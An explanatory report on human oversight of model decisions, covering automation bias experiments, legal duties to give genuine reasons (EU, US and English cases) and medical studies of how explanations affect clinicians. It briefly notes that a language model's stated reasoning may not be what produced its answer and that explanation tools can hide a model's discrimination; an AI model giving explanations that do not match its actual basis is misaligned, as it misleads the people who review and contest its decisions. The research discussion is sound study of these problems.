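Almost none of the conditions that encourage people to test an answer hold for the official who sees 0.81 before he opens the file. He knows from the start that he will have to sign a letter, but he also knows that his manager wants the backlog cleared and regards the model as reliable. If he has no opinion yet, adopting the model's answer takes the least effort. Once he has entered "refuse", he writes the letter to defend that decision. He might be more careful if he could not predict how a tribunal would react and enough applicants appealed for him to expect a hearing. A later section discusses having him judge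 the file before he sees the score.

This is an extrapolation from experiments on political opinions and mock trials. The official did not produce the score and may feel no loyalty to it, which would make it easier to reject than his own opinion. Experiments in which people follow a machine's advice are a better guide to how readily he would reject it.

### Following a machine that is sometimes wrong

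*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch several gauges and press buttons as they passed points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

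Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the instruments. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

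The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Overestimating its accuracy therefore does not explain why they relied on it.

The aid still improved the students' overall results, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. But a student who always followed it would have got 88 right. The students corrected some of the aid's errors but made almost as many of their own on events where it was right. As a result, even with perfect instruments for checking the aid, they outperformed it by less than one event in a hundred.

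The same figures show how much such a person's agreement raises the chance that an answer is right. The students responded correctly to 94% of the events for which the aid was right, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. If a housing official approved right and wrong answers at those rates, his approval would multiply the odds that an answer was right by 94/65, or about 1.4. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then have a chance of about 85%. That is better than Anna's 80.5%, but far short of Ben's 95%. The comparison is rough, because the students had several things to do at once and only seconds to respond to some events. An official has longer for each file, but checking a benefit claim also takes much more work than reading a gauge.

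Accountability has had mixed effects on this kind of error. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check the automation more often, but they may already have been more careful people. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than the others only when they were not held accountable. Pilots already answer for their flying, so the experiment may have added little to their sense of accountability. If so, requiring another signature from an official who already signs dozens of forms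 a week may also have little effect.

None of these three experiments asked people to write reasons for the machine's answer. Writing could send the official back to the file, where he might notice that the reason does not hold. It could also produce a fluent defence, as it did for the people holding the wrong photograph. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether he has to look for evidence against the answer as well as for it.

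Routine makes the search less likely. If a model is right 94% of the time, an official has to check about seventeen files to find one mistake. After a few weeks he could reasonably conclude that checking wastes his time, and begin approving answers out of habit. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls such oversight "procedural theater" and cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the law draws too simple a line between automated decisions and human ones. The article is a commentary and does not measure how common the problem is. Skitka's experiment shows that people can neglect a check even in a single session, without weeks of boredom or quotas.

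### A double standard

Zerilli's complaint that we hold machines to a higher standard than people is harder to dismiss if people misreport their own reasons. He and his co-authors based it on psychology in 2019, arguing that human decisions also depend on hunches nobody can inspect and that people invent reasons for them afterwards. The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a similar argument and cites the switched-photograph experiment as evidence.

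In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, a reply to a critic of AI in organisations, Przegalinska argues that critics often compare machines with an idealised picture of human judgement, although real organisations also ignore warning signs and let procedure replace thought. She thinks the relevant comparison is between people working with machines and people working without them, and she calls the evidence on it mixed.

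Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people invent reasons but argues that the comparison leaves out how those reasons affect later decisions. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires somebody with even less experience, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she tends to bring her later decisions into line with the reason she gave. Even if that reason was false when she gave it, it becomes a better guide to how she decides afterwards.

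He finds some support for this in later work on choice blindness. People who had explained why they preferred a face they had not actually chosen tended to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. In a study by Strandberg and co-authors, people rated a political statement and were then falsely told they had endorsed the opposite view. Many did not notice, and a week later their opinions were still closer to the false answer, especially if they had given reasons for it.

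An explanation program has no such effect on the model it describes. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that, because of a correlation, wrongly attributes those predictions to age. The explanation will remain wrong until a programmer finds the error, because nothing in the program makes the model use age. Letting the program control the model would solve this, but the decisions would then follow the simple explanation, and nobody would need the complex model.

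Peters does not claim that human explanations are always better, and he knows of no experiment that has compared how well the two kinds predict later decisions. As indirect evidence that people generally live up to their stated reasons, he notes that accusations of inconsistency are uncommon. That may be partly because few people can notice inconsistency, since a refused applicant, for example, sees only her own letter. Being bound by a reason also has no benefit if the reason is bad, and Strandberg's participants had become attached to opinions they were tricked into thinking were their own.

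Models are easier to test than people, an advantage that neither side of this argument gives much weight. To find out what influenced people, Nisbett and Wilson needed groups of strangers and Johansson needed sleight of hand, but the city can change one entry in a file and run its model again. It can't do this with an official, who would remember the first version of the file when judging the second. The ease of getting this evidence is a reason to ask for more of it about a model's decisions than about a person's.

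Peters also limits his argument to comparing a person deciding alone with a machine deciding alone. In the housing office, the model produces the score and the official supplies the reason, so his commitment to that reason can conflict with the score. After refusing one woman over a missing payslip, he will eventually open a low-scoring file that also lacks one. He can refuse that claim too, which follows his reason but overrules the model, or accept it and break his commitment, which only people with access to both files could detect.

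## What reasons does the law require for a decision made with a model?

A court or tribunal could order the city to produce both files, but how it used them would depend on what the law requires of a stated reason. Under a strict rule, the city's letter must name what led to the refusal. A letter about the missing payslip would then be unlawful, because the payslip did not affect the score. Under a more lenient rule, the letter would be lawful if the city's regulations permit a refusal when a payslip is missing.

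Most of the law on decisions like this one is closer to the strict rule. European data protection law and American credit law both require the reasons that actually led to the decision, and American and English courts are reluctant to accept reasons that a public body first gives after it has been sued. The rules differ on whether a true reason must also be a good one, and most applicants can do little to check whether the reason they received is true.

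### When a score is already a decision

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

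The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody sign each one. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

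The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw that a narrower reading would leave nobody to explain the score. SCHUFA would not have to, because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates it.

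In that case, one company passed a score to another, whereas the city both runs the model and makes the decision. Still, the court's reasoning suggests that a decision signed by an official falls under Article 22 if the official nearly always follows the score. An approval rate as high as Anna's would be evidence of that but not proof, because an official who independently checked an excellent model would also agree with it almost every time.

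### "Actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Viennese court hearing the case saw clear signs that the refusal had been based on a different assessment.

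The CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons that led to them. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described, it had to explain how it arrived at the real one.

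A justification that played no part in the decision does not meet this standard, however good it is. If the city's refusals count as automated decisions, a letter that mentions only the payslip does not give the applicant the explanation they can demand under the GDPR.

The explanation must also be intelligible. The judges thought neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise enough. They suggested that the Viennese court might accept a statement of how much CK's result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, says the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used "and how they have been used".

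A list of SHAP contributions would only partly satisfy this ruling. It would tell the housing applicant which facts mattered but, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed, not necessarily what would happen if they changed. The city would do better to rerun the model and tell her that average values for her number of addresses and time in her job would have lowered her score from 0.81 to 0.55, below the refusal threshold. That explanation is short, true and about her own file. The city could still choose among many such true explanations, and the judgment sets no rule for choosing.

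CK may also be unable to check what the agency tells her. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted her to receive the formula, the value given to each fact about her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could test the explanation. The CJEU did not require the agency to give her all of this. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access to trade secrets was incompatible with the GDPR.

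CK therefore has a right to a true explanation but may depend on an official body to find out whether it is true. That division of labour is reasonable, since Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found that checking explanations often requires access to the model. However, the authority needs the staff and the will to check, which the judgment does not provide.

Some national courts had required less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights that applied across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The housing applicant could learn from such weights that income matters most on average, even though her addresses raised her own score. Disclosing only these weights is hard to reconcile with the later CJEU ruling, which concerns how a company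 used one person's data to obtain a specific result.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

Two newer European laws apply even if a person makes the final decision. The first, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, lets a borrower ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Countries had to apply it through their own legislation from 20 November 2026. Górski points out that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's, because nobody has to show that the lender relied solely or strongly on the score.

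The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. So a lender can hardly leave its model out when it explains a refusal. The duty is otherwise vague, and Górski notes that it could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a set of mathematical formulas. A later section discusses his argument that the explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

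The second law is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, which is why Górski regards the Consumer Credit Directive as the relevant law for loans.

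Article 86 could let the housing applicant ask what the model contributed even if the official's part in the decision is large enough to take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The payslip letter would not be an adequate answer because it does not mention the model. A SHAP list alone would also be inadequate, because it shows what raised the score but not the refusal threshold or whether officials ever overrule the model.

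It is less clear when she can use the right. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed many of the Act's rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in the annex. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the amendment postponed them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date appears to have stayed at 2 August 2026.

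But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A city could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to anything. The applicant could answer that the article refers directly to the annex, which has listed benefit systems from the beginning. The postponed sections also contain the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them, so even if her right already exists, she may not know that a model was involved.

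### The principal reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons since long before modern machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender's statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for refusing credit or taking other adverse action. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal" reasons, and a lender cannot write only that the applicant's score was too low or that she failed to meet its internal standards.

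Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with her ability to repay. If a lender uses both a scoring system and human judgement, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed.

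The lender does not have to defend these factors to the applicant or explain how they counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough as a stated reason. If an American bank had used the city's model to refuse her a loan, it would have had to name her addresses and her time in her job. It could not have named the missing payslip, although most people would think the payslip was a better reason.

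Under the commentary, a lender using a points system may also pick as the principal reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results. In this example, the pass mark is 90, and the figures in brackets are the applicant's shortfalls.

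| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 (15) | 38 (18) |
| Repayment record | 30 | 40 (10) | 44 (14) |
| Time at address | 10 | 18 (8) | 32 (22) |
| Total | 60 | 93 (33) | 114 (54) |

A lender that gives two reasons would name income and repayment record under the first comparison, but time at address and income under the second. Both letters would comply with the regulation, so the stated reasons can depend on the choice of reference population, as the "main reason" did in the earlier SHAP example.

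For a system that only adds points, the shortfall against all applicants equals the size of the SHAP contribution, as long as the program uses all applicants as its reference population and fills in unknown facts independently. A SHAP list for such a system would satisfy the American rule almost by definition. But a neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so an explanation program has to supply the contributions. There are no real shortfalls to compare them with, so it is unclear what "substantially similar" means.

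In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders could not use a complex model if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Terms.Law's *Automated decision-making and explainability* (2025) summarises this as a rule that lenders could not "hide behind AI". The Bureau also noted that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

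A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against picking the closest item from the regulation's sample checklist when that item did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act, Regulation B and its commentary stayed in force, so lenders must still give the actual reasons for their decisions, and applicants can still sue them. The withdrawal removed the bureau's stated view that a lender must validate its explanation program. This matters because explanation methods often disagree, as Krishna and colleagues found, and the regulation does not prescribe one. State law may add duties, and Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect in January 2027.

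### Reasons that arrive late

Public bodies also face a rule about when they give their reasons. The American version comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert it on the same terms as other shareholders. The SEC relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal. The Court did not accept the SEC's argument that its own experience justified the order anyway, because it would judge the order only on the grounds that the SEC had originally relied on.

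An agency may later explain its original reason more fully, but it may not add a new one unless it makes a new decision. The Court confirmed this in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents*, a 2020 case about immigration policy. These cases bind federal agencies. An American city would answer mainly to state law and to the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires an official who ends someone's welfare payments to state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

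The leading English case on reasons given after a decision is about housing. Mr Ermakov applied to Westminster City Council as homeless and said that his family had left their home in Greece because of harassment. The council wrote that it was not satisfied about the harassment and treated the family as intentionally homeless. When he challenged the decision, an official swore that he had believed the family but thought they could reasonably have stayed. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council rely on the new reason and quashed the decision. Courts may accept late evidence that clarifies a reason, and in exceptional cases evidence that corrects or adds to one, but they should be very cautious about evidence that contradicts the original letter.

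*Ermakov* shows that a rule against late reasons can exclude true ones. The court held the council to the reasons in its letter, even though the official may have been honest when he later explained what he had really thought. Without such a rule, public bodies could send out careless letters and repair them only for the few people who sued. A later English case, *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), listed factors for judges to consider before accepting late reasons. One is the risk that someone composed the reasons afterwards to support the decision, which comes close to rationalisation.

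Suppose the city's first letter states only that the applicant's score was too high, and the city produces a SHAP list when she sues. The list would arguably explain the original reason more fully, if the city ran SHAP on the version of the model that scored her. Suppliers replace models, so it would be safer to calculate and store the list on the day of the decision. If the city first mentioned the payslip in court, that would be a new reason, which an American or English judge would probably disregard.

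The city cited the payslip in its first letter, so rules about late reasons don't help the applicant. Those rules assume that reasons given with a decision are more likely to be genuine than reasons given in court. This was sensible when the person who made the decision also wrote the letter, but a language model can write a justification seconds after the score appears, soon enough to send with the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) examines whether officials may lawfully obtain justifications this easily, and discusses thinking as a duty they cannot delegate.

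UK data protection guidance covers the content of a reason as well as its timing. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, defines a rationale explanation as "the reasons that led to a decision", given in accessible language. The payslip letter is accessible but doesn't meet this definition, because the payslip did not lead to the decision.

### Contrived reasons

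American courts can also reject a reason that an agency gave on time. In 2018, the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But documents showed that Ross had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

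In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported his choice. But it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because his stated reason seemed contrived. In the majority's view, the purpose of requiring reasons is to make agencies give genuine ones that courts and the public can examine.

The ruling has limited reach. Judges ordinarily do not investigate officials' thinking, and they do not reject a stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated reasons. If the housing official relied partly on the payslip and partly on the score, a court might accept a letter that cited only the payslip. The challengers in the census case also had internal emails and other documents that few litigants obtain, whereas a benefit applicant has only the letter.

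She has an advantage they lacked, because the city can rerun its model with the payslip added. She would also need the city's records of low-scoring files without a payslip, to show that the official would have accepted her claim at a lower score. A court that understood this and ordered the test could find out more about the city's real reasons than the Supreme Court could about Ross's, with much less effort.

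### When a true reason is not good enough

Public law requires more than American credit law does, because a public body's reason must usually be adequate as well as true. In the 1983 case *State Farm*, which Deeks discusses in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the Supreme Court required an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". European Union law also imposes a duty to give reasons, which *Reasoned A(I)dministration* describes as a pillar of administrative law that technology now challenges.

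A SHAP list can show that three addresses in two years raised the applicant's score, but not why people who move often should be less entitled to housing benefit. The city would need other evidence, such as a study showing that claims with high scores are usually invalid. Legal scholars disagree about how much more courts should require. Deeks reports that Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think an agency can generally meet the present standard by showing that its algorithm works as intended and serves a justified aim. Danielle Citron worries that judges cannot properly review a decision without seeing the rules the agency applied.

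Coglianese and Lehr may well be right about regulations, where courts have long deferred to agencies on complicated technical predictions. Their argument is weaker for an individual refusal, because a model can be right 80% of the time, as the city's is, and still be wrong about this applicant. Deeks expects courts to want explanations of the whole model for regulations and of the particular case for individual decisions. She also suggests that courts may defer less to an agency that bought an opaque model from a private company, because the prediction would rest on the company's expertise and not the agency's.

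Deeks would let judges work out the details case by case, choosing the kind of explanation that suits the dispute. This approach is flexible, but she is rather optimistic about the tools. She presents surrogate models as a way of reconstructing an opaque model's reasoning, although they are built only from its inputs and outputs. A judge who accepted a surrogate for its high fidelity could miss the kind of discrimination that Aïvodji and colleagues hid.

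Courts have sometimes avoided the problem by requiring a reason independent of the model. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced in Wisconsin objected that the judge had considered his risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose maker kept its workings secret. The state's supreme court ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine the sentence, and must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

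This is the closest these cases come to accepting an adequate justification in place of an explanation of the model. It is defensible if the other factors would have been enough. But the only evidence that they were was the judge's word, and the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were just as sure that the position of the stockings had not influenced them. The claim would have been much stronger if the judge had written down a provisional sentence before he saw the score.

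A successful challenge to the reasons may still leave the outcome unchanged. After losing in the Supreme Court in 1943, the SEC reconsidered, reached the same result relying on its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the mistake. In the housing case, the city could have another official decide the claim without seeing the score. If she refused it because of the missing payslip, her letter could be identical to the first, but the reason it gave would be the real one.

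## How are opaque models' answers justified in medicine and health insurance?

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model can give her own reasons more easily than the housing official can. She sees the scan as well as the model's answer, she has spent years learning to read scans, and a laboratory test may later show whether she was right. She also has to explain herself more often, since the patient will ask why she recommends surgery and colleagues may question her at a case meeting. Health insurers use automated tools too, mostly to decide what they will pay for, and the argument there has been about whether any doctor looked at the case at all.

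### From the model's output to the doctor's diagnosis

When an MRI scan shows a glioma, a kind of brain tumour, the surgeon wants to know whether it is a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, because that affects whether she operates, takes a tissue sample first or waits. She may consult a model that answers with a single word. She compares the answer with the scan, the patient's age and the symptoms, then records a diagnosis under her own name. Her note will mention a feature such as a bright rim around a dark centre, because her colleagues recognise that as a reason. The model may have responded to the rim or to something else.

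If she had decided before she saw the output, her note is faithful whatever the model did. If the output changed her mind and she then looked for a rim, her case is more like Anna's in the housing office.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses the philosopher Maya Krishnan's list of difficulties that an opaque model creates for a doctor. She may not be justified in accepting an answer whose basis she can't follow. She can't tell whether bias or a meaningless correlation produced it. When she and the model disagree, she has no rational way to settle the disagreement. An explanation is supposed to help with all of these. Experiments can measure part of that help by testing whether doctors who are given explanations follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

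### Explanations of a model that is wrong on purpose

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how a model's predictions affected the diagnoses of more than 450 clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. The clinicians read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the likely cause. They read two cases without AI, for a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and six with a model's prediction. Some also saw a heat map for each prediction.

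The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One was biased towards predicting pneumonia when the patient was 80 or older. Predictions from biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing heat maps with the predictions reduced that loss by 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. As with the wolf and husky classifier, the bad reason was visible, yet most of the damage remained even though the readers were professionals. One reason may be that bones and lungs overlap on a chest X-ray, so a clinician who expects pneumonia can mistake a bright patch over a rib for a sign of it.

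### A truthful heat map that changed little

The glioma case comes from an experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to grade tumours on 25 scans. For each scan, the surgeon graded the tumour, saw the model's answer and could revise the grade, then saw a heat map and could revise it again. Tissue analysis had already established the correct grades.

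The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% after seeing the model's answer and 88.5% after seeing the heat map. The second increase was not statistically significant. The model was right about 22 of the 25 scans (88.0%), so a surgeon who always copied it would have done about as well as the assisted surgeons did on average. Jin and colleagues concluded that accuracy rose mainly because the surgeons moved towards the model's answers, since they changed their own only when they disagreed with it.

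The researchers chose the heat map by comparing 16 methods on how faithfully each reflected the model's decisions, and SmoothGrad came out best. The explanation was therefore about as faithful as the available tools allowed, but it still didn't help surgeons recognise the three wrong answers. It showed them which areas the model was sensitive to, but they wanted to know which clinical features the model had found there.

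### Reasoning in words

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a much larger effect from text. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from a medical journal's series of diagnostic puzzles. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

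Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. Those who saw only the diagnosis were right 5.0 points more often, and those who saw the list 2.5 points more often, but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

But the three groups did not receive equally good advice. GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, against 15 for the bare diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. The reasoning group stayed ahead after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when the analysis kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. On those cases the radiologists with the list scored 95.8%, those with the reasoning 94.0%, those with the bare diagnosis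 89.6% and those without help 77.6%. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction removes the cases where the form of the advice could matter most, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. Still, the full 12.2 points can't be credited to explanation.

### Two studies of the same skin lesions

The dermatology experiments used explanations in dermatologists' own terms. The researchers trained a model on images of melanomas and harmless moles that dermatologists had annotated with their reasons, so that it could name a suspicious feature and mark its location. The first study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found that the explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but did not measurably improve their accuracy compared with seeing the predictions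 alone.

The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain. In it, 76 dermatologists judged 16 images, first with the model's diagnosis alone and later with the diagnosis and its explanation. Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, but the effect varied. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

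Every participant saw the same images twice, with explanations only the second time. A second look at a difficult mole might by itself raise accuracy by a point or two. Testing this would have required another group that saw the images twice without explanations.

### Why the results differ

The table shows, in percentage points, how much doctors gained from the model's answer alone and how much they gained when an explanation came with it.

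| Experiment | Gain from the answer alone | Further gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary models | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | −11.3 | +2.3 |
| Jin and colleagues, heat map | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Spitzer and colleagues, reasoning | +5.0 | +7.2 |
| Spitzer and colleagues, list of five | +5.0 | −2.5 |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | not measured | +2.8 |

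Much of the variation in results comes from how often the model was wrong and whether a doctor could have noticed. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice will seem to help if the advice is good. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges that agreement with wrong advice is a separate question. Jabbour, at the other extreme, tested biased models.

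The timing of the model's advice also matters. Jin's surgeons committed to a judgement before they saw the model's output, which probably made them slower to change their minds. The radiologists saw the reasoning along with the case. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors received them early but had little effect once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. Having doctors judge a case before they see the model's advice keeps their check on it independent, but may also be the arrangement in which they benefit least from good advice.

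The form of the explanation also makes some difference. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, and 37 of them used heat maps or similar methods. Clinicians usually liked the maps and felt that they understood them. But the better-designed studies seldom found that maps improved decisions, and one experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions found that maps did not make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Results were more encouraging for explanations that gave doctors something to compare, such as similar past cases, or evidence both for and against a diagnosis, though those experiments had only 16 and 10 clinicians. Still, the results fit the psychology described in the previous sections, because someone defending an answer would not look for evidence against it.

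Ud Din and colleagues report that explanations improved decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but that count is too high. It includes Jin's experiment because of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of that rise came before anyone saw a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because fewer than ten clinicians took part. Only six studies aimed to measure whether explanations protect doctors from the model's mistakes, and two of those found that explanations made doctors more susceptible to them.

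In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (2026), 21 dental students and dentists reading X-rays moved towards an AI program's judgements and became more confident even in decisions that were wrong. A confident dentist will defend a diagnosis more convincingly to a patient.

### Better decisions from explanations that may be false

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning worked because it let radiologists see where the model had gone wrong, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who read the reasoning accepted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the bare diagnosis accepted 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the few accompanying words were correct, so the reasoning gave no visible advantage in catching mistakes. The harm came from the list, whose first item radiologists accepted between 63% and 80% of the time when it was wrong, perhaps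 because five named options look like a complete set.

By the rule in the first section, a radiologist's agreement multiplied the odds that a diagnosis was right by about 3 when she had read the reasoning, and by at most 1.4 when she had read the list. If the model was right 80% of the time, agreement from a radiologist who had read the reasoning would raise the probability that the diagnosis was right to about 92%. Her agreement is a weaker check than Ben's but a much stronger one than Anna's.

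When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it about as often whether its reasoning was also right (90.8% of the time) or contained errors (94.0%). "Right" here means medically correct. Nobody tested whether the reasoning in the text had produced the diagnosis, and experiments on language models' reasoning show that it may not have. The text could still help radiologists by reminding them of a disease they had forgotten, which they could then look for on the scan.

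A hospital in Shanghai has adjusted a model's explanations to suit the doctors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has recommended insulin doses at Zhongshan Hospital since December 2022. Each dose is explained with a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of inputs. At first, specialists judged only 52.5% of the items in these explanations to be fully correct. The researchers then added medical rules to the explanation program as constraints and revised them until a panel of doctors was satisfied. The share of items judged fully correct rose to 74.3%.

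In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. The original explanation treated this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added the constraint to the explanation, leaving the dosing model unchanged, the combination counted as a reason for a higher dose.

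Constraining the explanations this way is defensible when inputs overlap, because many sets of contributions then imitate the model almost equally well, and it is reasonable to choose the set that agrees with medical knowledge. Confirming that this is what happened would require comparing how closely the explanations fit the model with and without the constraint. If the constraint made the fit worse, the explanations describe what a sensible model would have done, not what this one did. And if the dosing model had learned to give less insulin when blood sugar rose, the constraint would hide that error from the doctor.

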